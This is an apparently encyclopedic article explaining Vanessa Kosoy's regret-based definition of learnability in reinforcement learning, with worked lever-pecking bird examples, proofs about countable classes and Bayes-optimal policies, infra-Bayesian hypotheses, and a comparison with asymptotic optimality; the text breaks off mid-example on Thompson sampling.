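# Learnability defined by regret that vanishes as the time discount approaches one

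## Regret, discounting and the programme that uses them

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that collect rewards while acting in environments they do not fully know. Such an agent makes mistakes as it learns, and its regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), uses regret to define learnability. Roughly, a set of possible environments is learnable if an agent can bring its regret towards zero in every one of them as it comes to care about the distant future almost as much as about the present. The definition is part of Kosoy's larger research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda.

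### Agents and environments

A bird stands in front of two levers. At each step it pecks one, and a feeder either drops a seed or doesn't. The peck is an action, the seed or its absence is an observation, and the record of both so far is the history.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action from the history so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the latest action. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same two definitions for what they call general reinforcement learning. These definitions are broad enough that an environment can be a lever that gives a reward only after three steps of rest, or one whose odds drift over the years.

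A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every finite history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation. Suppose a bird can peck two levers, and the left lever drops a seed nine times in ten and the right lever five times in ten. The bird chooses its first lever at random with equal probability, then stays with a lever after a seed and switches after a miss. The history "left, seed, left, no seed" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.045. Every expected value below is an average over histories, weighted by their probabilities.

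The bird doesn't know how likely each lever is to give a reward. A hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent or its designer treats as possible. The bird's class has two members, L and R. In L, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.5, and in R these probabilities are swapped.

### Discounted utility and the effective horizon

Give the bird a reward of 1 for a seed and 0 for none. It would be natural to add up the rewards and prefer the policy with the larger sum, but over an endless future this fails. As Jan Leike notes in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the infinite sum may diverge, and then it cannot rank two policies that both earn without end. The standard repair is to pick a number γ between 0 and 1, the time discount, and to weight a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t:

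U = (1−γ) Σ γ^t r_t, with t running from 0 to infinity.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), so the factor (1−γ) makes them sum to one. U is therefore a weighted average of the rewards, with more weight on earlier ones, and lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do.

The factor 1 − γ makes losses comparable across different values of γ. Without it, a bird that loses an average of 0.4 seeds per step for ever has a loss of 40 at γ = 0.99 and 400 at γ = 0.999, although it behaves equally badly in both cases. With the factor, the loss is 0.4 both times.

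The effective horizon measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks. Many papers, including *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), define it as 1/(1−γ) steps. The first n steps carry a share 1−γ^n of the total weight, so at γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps and covers about 63% of the weight. Other authors choose a share of the weight first and then count steps. Marcus Hutter, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the point where half the weight has passed, which is ln(1/2)/ln γ steps. Kim and Lee use the smallest number of steps after which at most a chosen fraction η of the weight remains.

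| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight within it | Steps carrying half the weight | Steps carrying 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | 693 | 4,603 |

For γ near one, all these counts grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so the choice among them changes only constants. The horizon also moves with the agent, so the bird looks exactly as far ahead at step 1,000 as it did at step 0. Hutter contrasts this with weights that fall off like a power of t, under which the horizon grows in proportion to elapsed time.

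### Regret

The regret of a policy in one environment is the best expected utility that any policy could reach there, minus the policy's own:

Reg(π, μ, γ) = max over π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − E[U | π, μ].

Here μ is the environment and π is the policy. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret this way for the environments it treats, with U already scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so regret lies in that range too. The definition compares π with a policy that knows the environment but can't predict its random outcomes. In L, the best policy is to peck left forever. Its utility is 0.9 because one seed in ten fails to drop, but its regret is zero.

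A bird that always pecks left has regret 0 in L and 0.4 in R, whatever γ is. A more careful bird alternates between the levers until it has tried each ten times, then settles on the one that gave more seeds, tossing a coin if they tie. It settles on the worse lever about 1.9% of the time. At γ = 0.99 its regret is about 0.043 in either environment, mostly from the test. At γ = 0.999 the regret falls to about 0.011, because the twenty test steps now count for very little. Most of the remaining regret comes from the risk of settling on the wrong lever, which doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. To reduce that risk, a bird with a longer horizon has to test for longer.

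So far each environment has its own regret. A prior, meaning a probability for each member of the class, turns these into a single number, the Bayesian regret:

BReg(π, γ) = Σ ζ(μ) Reg(π, μ, γ), where ζ(μ) is the prior probability of μ.

With even odds on L and R, and γ = 0.99, the stubborn bird has Bayesian regret 0.2 and the careful one 0.043. With 95% on L, the stubborn bird has the lower Bayesian regret, at 0.02, but in R it still loses 0.4 forever. A small average can hide a large regret in an environment with low prior probability, so it matters whether a guarantee covers the average or every member of the class. Kosoy observes that a bound on Bayesian regret over N equally likely hypotheses gives a bound N times as large for each hypothesis, since no term in the average can be negative. When N is large, that factor can make the second bound useless.

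Most theoretical work defines regret without a discount, as the expected shortfall summed over T steps, and studies how this total grows with T. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls this growth rate the main quantity of interest in the field. Total regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

In R, the stubborn bird's total regret is 0.4T, which is linear. The careful bird loses 4 seeds during its test and then about 0.008 seeds per step, so its regret is also linear but grows about fifty times more slowly. If the number of test pecks is instead a large enough multiple of log T, the chance of a wrong choice falls fast enough that total regret grows only like log T, and the bird learns in the usual sense.

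Discounted and undiscounted regret correspond roughly. The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) corresponds to the horizon T, and normalised regret to average regret. If total regret grows like √T, average regret falls like 1/√T, and the discounted counterpart is normalised regret that falls like √(1−γ). Kosoy's paper introduces learning in undiscounted terms, as regret that grows sublinearly in the planning horizon, and then does its mathematics with γ.

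### Finite MDPs

With levers, today's peck doesn't change tomorrow's odds. Planning becomes necessary once actions change the situation, and the standard model for that is the finite Markov decision process, or finite MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and action alone.

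Suppose the bird sits in a tree where it earns 0.5 per step. It would earn 0.8 per step in another tree, but the flight takes one step, in which it earns nothing. If it stays, its utility is 0.5. If it sets off at once, it earns 0.5 at step 0, nothing at step 1 and 0.8 from step 2 on, for a utility of 0.5(1−γ) + 0.8γ². The better action therefore depends on the discount, and flying is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.625.

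An agent that knows the MDP needs only the present state to act optimally, but one that is still learning also needs its history, which is its evidence about which MDP it is in. Any environment can be treated as an MDP by using whole histories as states, but then there are infinitely many states and the agent never sees the same one twice. Finiteness lets the agent reuse what it has learned, which is why so many explicit regret bounds (theorems that put an upper limit on regret) concern finite MDPs. Murphy gives a typical one: with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps each, the best possible worst-case regret over T steps is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore only doubles the regret. However, this bound relies on episodes, which is a problem for Kosoy's purposes.

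### What the learning-theoretic agenda is for

Kosoy set out the agenda in July 2018 and revised it in April 2023. Current work in learning theory, such as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), still refers to both versions. The agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she tells Petillo that an agent is a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. Humans are agents in this sense, and aliens would be too. The programme takes its name from statistical and computational learning theory, the mathematics of when and how fast one can learn from data. One of its starting points is AIXI, Hutter's idealised and uncomputable agent, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and acts to maximise expected reward. The programme studies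 what AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory leave out.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who wrote *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* for non-specialists, calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first". One writes down a property that would make an AI system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably have it. The second step uses regret bounds, which limit how far the agent's expected utility can fall short of the best attainable. If the utility function measures what people actually want, a regret bound also limits how badly the agent can serve them, and Kosoy holds that to this extent a performance guarantee is an alignment guarantee. In Byrnes's deliberately silly example, the objective is that nobody gets killed, so an algorithm with a guaranteed high score won't kill many people.

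The argument is sound, but it depends on the reward being the right one. An agent with tiny regret for the wrong reward pursues the wrong thing very competently. Part of the agenda is therefore to find ways for an agent to learn from a human what is valuable or safe, with a guarantee that covers the human's goals. The size of the bound also matters. At an effective horizon of a million steps, a normalised regret of 0.01 allows an agent to earn nothing during its first 10,000 steps.

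The definition also requires the true environment to belong to the hypothesis class, and the real world surely doesn't. Kosoy presents this as a central gap in the existing theory in an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP. Her answer, infra-Bayesianism, replaces each single environment in the class with a set of environments, so that a hypothesis can describe some aspects of the world and leave others unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which she wrote with Alex Appel, proves regret bounds for such models. The version with ordinary environments comes first and is already difficult.

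Byrnes has a different worry, that Kosoy's analysis treats agents as more or less Bayesian when many successful learning algorithms don't look Bayesian at all. Kosoy replies in the comments that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to some natural prior, whatever goes on inside it. She thinks this holds for deep reinforcement learning too, but grants that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. Her reply is a fair answer to the worry that these algorithms don't look Bayesian, since regret depends on how an algorithm behaves and not on its internal form, but her claim remains a conjecture for the deep learning systems now in use.

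Much of the theory of regret divides time into episodes and either returns the agent to its starting state after each one or takes its earlier actions as given when calculating regret. Kosoy objects that an agent can then do irreparable damage (walk into a "trap") and still have sublinear regret, because the damage doesn't count towards regret in later episodes. Algorithms that explore at random will enter every trap they come across. That may be acceptable for a program that plays a game a million times in simulation, but Kosoy's examples are a spaceship and a surgical operation, in cases where no simulation is faithful enough to train on. She therefore studies an agent with a single uninterrupted life, in which early mistakes continue to count. Such an agent has no growing number of episodes in which to improve, so she gives it time to learn by lengthening its horizon, letting γ approach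 one.

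## The definition of learnability, part by part

A class H of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies {π_γ}, one for each γ from 0 up to but not including 1, such that for every environment μ in H

Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Such a family learns the class. Kosoy first gave the definition in 2017, with a time scale t in place of γ. A reward n steps ahead had weight proportional to e^(−n/t), and t went to infinity. Setting γ = e^(−1/t) turns one version into the other, and for large t the effective horizon is about t steps. Kosoy regards the geometric weights as a convenience. Her results would look much the same for an agent that counted all rewards equally up to step t and ignored later ones.

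Under an earlier and more common definition, used in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), a class is learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed sublinear regret. Kosoy's version differs mainly in that the policy can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. For that reason, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a recent exposition that Kosoy commented on in draft, uses the name "non-anytime learnable". The exposition also uses losses instead of rewards, which changes only the signs.

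### The order of the quantifiers

The definition first requires that a family of policies exist, one for each value of the discount γ. It doesn't require a known way to find these policies, or that a computer could run them. No policy in the family has to be optimal in any environment, provided the policies get closer to optimal as γ approaches one.

The family of policies is fixed before the environment is chosen, so the same family has to work for every environment in the class. If the order were reversed, each environment μ could have its own family, made up of the optimal policy for μ at each discount γ. Those policies have zero regret in μ, so every class would be learnable. A class with only one environment is learnable for the same reason, however harsh that environment is. Learning is difficult only because the agent has to act before it knows which environment in the class it is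 in.

The discount appears twice in Reg(π_γ, μ, γ), first to select the policy and then to set the weights used to score it. The best achievable utility uses the same weights, and the policy that achieves it can change with γ, as it did for the bird that could fly to a better tree. The environment μ stays fixed as γ changes.

For example, suppose the left lever drops a seed half the time, and the right lever is either dead or slow. A slow lever gives nothing for its first N pecks and a seed at every peck after that. If N is 10,000, the bird can peck the right lever just over 10,000 times and then keep to whichever lever is better. This test uses up 63% of the total weight at γ = 0.9999 but only 1% at γ = 0.999999, so the regret tends to zero. If N instead grows with the horizon and always equals half of 1/(1−γ), the test uses up about 39% of the weight at every γ near one. The bird then loses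 about 0.2 if it tests a dead lever and about 0.11 if it ignores a slow one. Pecking the right lever only occasionally doesn't help, because the seeds then arrive too late to count for much. So no family can bring the regret to zero for both the dead lever and the slow one.

Kosoy's 2017 version allowed environments to change with the time scale. She wanted to cover worlds that contain other learning agents, whose horizons lengthen at the same time. Later statements of the definition keep each environment fixed.

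### A separate limit in each environment

One class contains the dead lever and a slow lever for every N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To learn it, the bird can peck the right lever (1−γ)^(−1/2) times and then keep the better lever. At γ = 0.9999 this test takes 100 pecks, enough to discover a slow lever with N = 50 but not one with N = 5,000. At γ = 0.99999999 it takes 10,000 pecks, enough to discover both. The bird discovers each slow lever once γ is close enough to one, and the test's share of the weight, roughly (1−γ)^(1/2), tends to zero, so this family of policies learns the class.

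Yet at every γ near one, this bird does badly on some lever in the class. When N is about half the effective horizon, the bird gives up too early and its regret exceeds 0.1. Raising γ fixes the problem for that lever, but the bird then has the same problem on levers with larger N. Learnability therefore does not guarantee a single γ at which the agent does well throughout the class, because at any γ some members may be slow enough to cause large regret.

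A uniform guarantee would give a single bound on regret for all members. Kosoy notes that such bounds are typically possible only with a cap on the complexity of the hypotheses. In the lever example, the cap would be a maximum N.

### Two levers: test, then commit

The class of environments with two ordinary levers is learnable. To prove this, let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the levers' mean rewards differ by Δ. The bird knows neither the means nor Δ. It tries each lever m times and then commits to the one with the higher average reward.

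The regret has two parts. During the test, the bird pecks the worse lever m times and loses Δ on average each time. No single step has a weight above 1−γ, so the test costs at most (1−γ)mΔ. After the test, the bird loses Δ per step if it has committed to the worse lever. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of independent quantities stray from their means, puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−mΔ²). The weights add up to one, so the second part is at most Δ·exp(−mΔ²), and together

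Reg ≤ (1−γ)mΔ + Δ·exp(−mΔ²).

With m fixed, the first term vanishes as γ approaches one but the second stays where it is. That was the trouble with the careful bird that tried each lever ten times at every discount. With m equal to a fixed share of the effective horizon, the second term vanishes and the first stays. The number of tries has to grow without limit, but more slowly than 1/(1−γ), and m = (1−γ)^(−1/2) satisfies both conditions. For Δ = 0.2 it gives these values, with m rounded up:

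| γ | Tries per lever | Cost of the test | Cost of a wrong choice | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 0.99999 | 317 | 0.0006 | under 0.000001 | 0.0006 |

The rule for m doesn't depend on Δ, so the same family works for every pair of levers. The convergence is also uniform in this class. When Δ is very small, the bird often picks the wrong lever, but that lever is nearly as good as the right one. At γ = 0.9999, the bound stays below 0.05 for every Δ. The definition doesn't require uniform convergence, as the slow levers showed.

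### Heaven and Hell

Now suppose the first move alone determines all the rewards. In environment E, moving left at step 0 leads to Heaven, where every reward is 1, and moving right leads to Hell, where every reward is 0. In environment F, the directions are swapped. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* takes this pair from Hutter's work on universal artificial intelligence.

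At step 0 the history is empty, so a policy must move left with the same probability p in both environments. Its regret is 1−p in E and p in F. These sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. This holds for every policy at every γ, so no family of policies can learn the pair.

Each environment alone is learnable, since a single policy is optimal in it. The pair is not learnable, because the only experiment that would distinguish E from F is the move that permanently determines the agent's rewards. A longer horizon gives more time for experiments but doesn't reduce the loss this one can cause.

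Any class that contains both E and F is also unlearnable, because a family that learned the larger class would also learn the pair. The class of all computable environments, which AIXI's prior covers, contains both. Kosoy concludes that no agent can have vanishing regret across that whole class, which is why she has to look for smaller classes or an outside source of information.

The result depends on how one describes the agent's uncertainty. In Kosoy's example, a fair coin tossed inside the environment decides which direction leads to Heaven, so there is one environment instead of two. No policy can do better than 1/2 in it, so every policy has zero regret and the class is learnable. Yet the agent's prospects are the same as under even odds on E and F. Regret includes the loss from not knowing which hypothesis is true, but not the loss from chance within a hypothesis. Whether a class is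 learnable can therefore depend on the modelling decision to treat uncertainty as one or the other.

### From finite classes to countable ones

A class is countable if its members can stand in a numbered list, even an endless one. For such classes it is enough to check finite pieces: *a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable.*

To prove this, list the environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. For each k, the first k environments form a finite subset, so some family, called family k, learns them. Its regret tends to zero in each of these k environments, so there is a threshold g_k < 1 such that its regret is under 1/k in all of them whenever γ > g_k. Choose the thresholds so that they increase towards one. Now build a new family that uses family 1 for γ up to g₂, family 2 for γ from g₂ to g₃, and so on. Take any environment in the list, say the seventh. The new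 family's regret there is under 1/7 once γ passes g₇, under 1/8 once γ passes g₈, and so on, so it tends to zero.

It matters that each piece is finite because k thresholds have a largest member, while infinitely many could get arbitrarily close to one. Countability matters because it gives every environment a numbered place in the list, so the switching eventually reaches it.

The theorem fails without countability. Suppose that at each step someone puts a seed behind one of the two levers, following a fixed infinite schedule such as left, left, right, left, and the bird gets the seed if it pecks that lever. If the schedule is one of k given schedules, the bird can always peck the lever that comes next in most of the schedules not yet ruled out. Each miss rules out at least half of the remaining schedules, so the bird misses at most log₂ k times and its regret is at most (1−γ)·log₂ k. Every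 finite set of schedules is therefore learnable.

The set of all schedules is uncountable, and no family learns it. If a fair coin determines the schedule step by step, any policy gets half the seeds on average, while a bird that knew the schedule would get them all. The average regret over schedules is therefore 1/2 at every γ. If some family's regret tended to zero on every schedule, its average regret would also tend to zero, contradicting the constant average of 1/2.

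Computer programs are countable, so the schedules they can generate are too, and that class is learnable. But no program can run a family that learns it. If one could, a second program could simulate the family one discount at a time and, at the steps that carry most of the weight for each discount, load the lever that the bird is less likely to peck. The resulting schedule would be computable, and the family would do badly on it. The theorem shows that a learning family exists, which is all the definition requires, but an agent that someone could build may need a smaller class.

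Uncountable classes can still be learnable. The two levers, for example, had a continuum of possible mean rewards, and one family learned them all. A proof that such a class is learnable has to use some structure that its members share.

### Bayes-optimal families

The construction with thresholds is artificial. A more natural candidate starts from a prior ζ and, for each γ, uses the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. This Bayes-optimal policy also has the highest expected utility under the prior, because the best achievable utility in each environment doesn't depend on the policy. A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every member of the class a positive probability.

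Kosoy proved in 2017 that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal family for any non-dogmatic prior learns it. The proof compares the Bayes-optimal family with another family already known to learn the class.

Fix a small number ε. Since the prior probabilities add up to one, finitely many environments carry all but ε of the total. The other environments contribute at most ε to the learning family's Bayesian regret, because regret never exceeds 1. In the finitely many that remain, its regret falls below ε once γ is close enough to one. Its Bayesian regret is then below 2ε, and since ε was arbitrary, it tends to zero. At each γ the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret at least as low, so that tends to zero as well. Finally, no term in the average is negative, so for each environment μ

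Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) ≤ BReg(π_γ, γ) / ζ(μ),

and the right-hand side tends to zero because ζ(μ) is a fixed positive number.

The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* reaches the same result by contradiction. It uses the dominated convergence theorem to move the limit inside the infinite sum, both for the family that learns the class and for the Bayes-optimal family, whose regret might not be known to have a limit. The direct argument moves the limit inside the sum only for the family that learns the class, where the limits exist by assumption.

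Countability matters because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many environments. Over the full set of seed schedules, the natural prior is the fair coin, which gives each schedule probability zero. Under that prior the two levers look equally good after every history, so even a bird that always pecks left is Bayes-optimal. Positive weight matters in countable classes too, because a policy can do arbitrarily badly in an environment with prior probability zero without affecting its Bayesian regret.

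Kosoy thinks someone who distrusts priors can accept the theorem as an argument for Bayesian agents. If any method succeeds in every environment of the class, then so does maximising expected utility under a prior, and in the limit the choice of prior makes no difference. The choice can still matter a lot at a particular γ, because the bound divides by the prior probability ζ(μ), which might be near one in a billion for a hypothesis that takes 30 bits to describe.

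Finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is also computationally intractable, even for a few small MDPs. The proof doesn't require exact optimality, because the same steps show that any family of policies whose Bayesian regret approaches the minimum learns the class. This allows for algorithms that need less computation, such as posterior sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the agent's current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while.

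The theorem assumes learnability and does not guarantee it. For example, with a prior of 0.4 on E and 0.6 on F, the Bayes-optimal policy moves right, and its regret in E is 1 at every discount.

### Communicating POMDPs

Bandits are environments in which each lever has fixed odds, and the test-and-commit argument extends to bandits with any finite number of levers. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* also lists guarantees of sublinear regret for finite MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

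A broader class is that of partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only an observation that may leave the state uncertain, as if the bird were flying between trees in fog. A POMDP is communicating if it has finitely many states and, from any state, some policy is certain to reach any other state eventually. The learnability of any class of communicating POMDPs follows from a result by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*. Their result requires only a positive chance of reaching each state from each other state, but the two conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many states, because an agent that acts at random will eventually reach every state.

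The agent can't return to the start to try a second strategy, and it doesn't know which state it is in. Even-Dar and colleagues replace the missing reset with a random walk. After enough random actions, the probability of being in each state hardly depends on where the walk began. If one walk halves the effect of the starting point, ten in a row cut it to about a thousandth. The walk also includes imaginary pauses, which make its true length random. Without them, in a world that alternates between two states, the final state would always depend on the starting state.

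The algorithm works in phases. In phase t, it tries every strategy that looks back at most t observations. It runs each one many times for t steps, with random walks between trials. It then repeats the best-scoring strategy, again with random walks in between, for much longer than it has run so far. The algorithm never stops doing random walks, but the share of time it spends on them falls roughly like (log t)/t. With probability one, the average reward approaches the best possible.

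This result is about average reward over infinite time, but it carries over to discounted reward because, if the running average of a sequence of rewards converges to some value, the discounted average converges to the same value as γ approaches one. The algorithm needs walks long enough for the POMDP it is in. For a finite set of POMDPs, the longest walk that any of them requires is long enough for all of them, and the theorem on finite subsets then extends the result to every countable class.

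Testing every strategy is too slow to be practical, because the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with t. Even-Dar and colleagues also give a version that builds a model of the world. It needs a number of steps that is exponential in the time an optimal strategy takes to show its average performance, but doesn't depend on the number of hidden states. Xiong, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*, later proved a total regret bound of order T^(2/3)·√(log T).

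### Sets of environments as hypotheses

These guarantees cover only environments in the class, so a family can learn the class and still behave absurdly outside it. Suppose the bird knows that the left lever always drops a seed and the right lever never does. In every environment in the class, a lamp above the levers lights up at random with some fixed probability. The bird's policy is to peck the right lever for as long as the lamp alternates strictly between off and on, then peck the left lever for ever once the pattern breaks. In every environment in the class, the pattern breaks after fewer than three steps on average, so the regret is below 3(1−γ) and the policy learns the class. But if the lamp really does alternate, the bird pecks the right lever for ever and never gets a seed. Adding the alternating lamp to the class would rule out this habit, but would still allow a similar one triggered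 by some other pattern that the class treats as very unlikely.

In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian formula of 2018, each hypothesis is a set Φ of environments, and a policy's score is the least expected utility it could get from any of them. A class of such sets is learnable if one family {π_γ} satisfies, for every Φ in the class,

max over π of min over μ in Φ of E[U | π, μ] − min over μ in Φ of E[U | π_γ, μ] → 0 as γ → 1.

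The first term is the highest utility that any policy can guarantee under Φ, and the second is the utility that π_γ guarantees. If each Φ contains a single environment, the formula reduces to the ordinary definition.

In the lamp example, one hypothesis can now be that the left lever always gives a reward, the right lever never does, and the lamp may do anything. Always pecking left then guarantees a utility of 1. The odd bird guarantees only 0, because the lamp might alternate forever. Its regret is therefore 1, and it no longer learns the class.

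Such a hypothesis is now called a crisp causal law, a rule that gives, for each policy, the set of probability distributions over histories that the policy might produce. The set is closed and convex, so it includes its limit points and every mixture of its members. The policy minimises the largest expected loss over the set, which is Kosoy's 2018 criterion with the sign reversed. Both theorems on countable classes hold with the same proofs when the worst-case utility of each hypothesis replaces expected utility.

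Several hypotheses of this kind can be true at once, since a hypothesis is true whenever the real environment belongs to it. An agent with low regret for all of them gets nearly the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees, but it may get no more than that. Suppose the left lever really gives a reward of 0.9, but the most precise true hypothesis in the class only narrows this to between 0.6 and 0.9, and guarantees less for the right lever. A policy that earns 0.6 then has no regret, even though always pulling the left lever would earn 0.9. A class with more precise hypotheses would fix this, but it is still unclear how detailed they would have to be for an agent in the real world.

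Worst-case scoring also changes which algorithms work. Suppose each lever's chance of reward can change from step to step within a fixed range, which is 0.6 to 0.9 for the left lever and 0.5 to 1 for the right. The bird doesn't know these ranges. The best guarantee is 0.6 per step, from always pecking left. A bird that tests both levers and then commits to the better one can miss this guarantee. If the chances are 0.6 on the left and 1 on the right during the test, the bird commits to the right lever, whose chance may then fall to 0.5 and stay there. The bird would then average 0.1 less per step than the guarantee.

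A bird that keeps updating its averages avoids this. If the right lever paid 1 for m pecks and then dropped to 0.5, its average would fall to 0.6 after another 4m pecks, and the bird would go back to the left lever. It would have earned 0.6 per peck over those 5m pecks, which is no worse than the guarantee. If the bird also tries every lever occasionally, at a frequency that falls towards zero, this method learns every class of such bandits.

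Kosoy has proved the corresponding result for POMDPs whose transition probabilities may vary within given sets. Classes of such POMDPs are learnable if the number of states is finite and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, however the probabilities vary within their sets. The Heaven and Hell pair does not meet that condition. It remains unlearnable as two separate hypotheses because a single environment counts as a set with one member.

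## Slow discounting compared with infinite time

Most earlier work on agents in unknown environments keeps the discount fixed and lets time run to infinity. Kosoy instead lets the discount approach one, and she explained why in the comments on the 2018 agenda. A critic there doubted that an asymptotic guarantee could be much use in a world with disasters. Kosoy replied that her guarantee is asymptotic in the discount rather than time, because a limit in time gives up most of the utility. She credited this point to the same critic, who had made it in an earlier discussion.

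That discussion was probably one about episodic reinforcement learning, in which Kosoy described an algorithm that picks a policy, follows it for roughly one effective horizon, and then picks again based on the rewards so far. As the agent ages, its average loss compared with switching to any one of those policies tends to zero. The critic objected that an agent that explores for a whole horizon is exploring for most of the time it cares about. Kosoy conceded that the guarantee was too weak because the agent would take far too long to learn. She wanted an agent that does well within its first horizon.

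A calculation supports the critic. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 policies for one horizon each. At γ = 0.99 the trials take 100,000 steps, after which less than 10^−436 of the discount weight remains. Raising γ doesn't help, because each trial lengthens with the horizon.

### Optimality in the limit of time

For a history h, let V*(h) be the best expected discounted reward that any policy could collect from h onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V^π(h) be what the policy π would collect from there. Then π is asymptotically optimal on a class if, in every environment of the class,

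V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where h_t is the history that π itself has produced by step t. The discount stays fixed throughout.

Since h_t is random, the gap can tend to zero in several senses. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version of optimality for deterministic environments. In later versions for random environments, an agent is strongly optimal if the gap tends to zero with probability one, and weakly optimal if the gap's running average does. A weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided the fraction of time they take up tends to zero. An agent is optimal in mean if the expected gap tends to zero. Such an agent can also make infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become ever less probable.

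Researchers look at infinite time because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, cites this as the reason not to test them after a fixed number of steps. Kosoy's definition has the same difficulty and also takes a separate limit in each environment. But it lengthens the period that counts, whereas asymptotic optimality excludes the early part of the agent's life.

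Asymptotic optimality is still hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter showed that, for any computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Suppose a bird can peck lever A, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or lever B, which gives nothing. A strongly optimal bird must eventually stop making long runs of pecks at B. A second environment is identical up to that time, but afterwards a long enough run at B unlocks a reward of 1 for every further peck there. The bird sees the same rewards in both environments, so it never makes that run, and it falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/4 forever.

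An agent can get around this in the weak sense by continuing to explore forever, but more and more rarely. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits the evidence, and at step t it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t. The bursts last about log t steps, so they eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but the share of time the agent spends on them tends to zero. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. However, no computer could run it.

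Agents that randomise can be strongly optimal. Such an agent can explore infinitely often even as its chance of exploring shrinks towards zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built one called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn by exploring. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, for any bounded horizon.

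This class contains the Heaven and Hell pair, which no family of policies can learn in Kosoy's sense, where the limit is in the discount. Yet a single agent is asymptotically optimal on the whole class, so asymptotic optimality does not imply learnability in that sense.

### Traps and late starts

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still attainable from the history it has reached. A bird in Hell gets 0 whatever it does, so V* and the gap are both 0, and the bird counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that actively pursues a policy leading to an inescapable "hell" state meets both of their definitions. They say the problem seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

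Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to take such risks. Suppose a door has never led anywhere good in the agent's experience. Some computable environments fit this evidence and have treasure behind the door. An agent that never opens the door falls short in those environments forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it. If there is a trap behind it, the agent will be caught. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes a proof that every asymptotically optimal agent in a sufficiently general class of environments is eventually incapacitated. The thesis also describes an agent called Mentee that explores only as a human mentor would. Mentee isn't asymptotically optimal, but in a simulated grid with traps it outperformed asymptotically optimal agents because they often fell into the traps.

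Asymptotic optimality also permits a bad start of any length. If a bird does nothing for a million steps and then pecks the best lever forever, its gap is zero from step 1,000,000 on. But at γ = 0.99, almost all of the discounted weight falls before that step, so the bird's utility from the start is almost zero.

This can happen without traps or contrived delays. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Jan Leike and colleagues study a version of Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling) in which the agent keeps to each draw for one effective horizon. They prove that this version is asymptotically optimal in mean on every countable class. They also describe n possible bandits, each with n+1 levers. The first lever always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The bandits differ only in which lever pays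 1.

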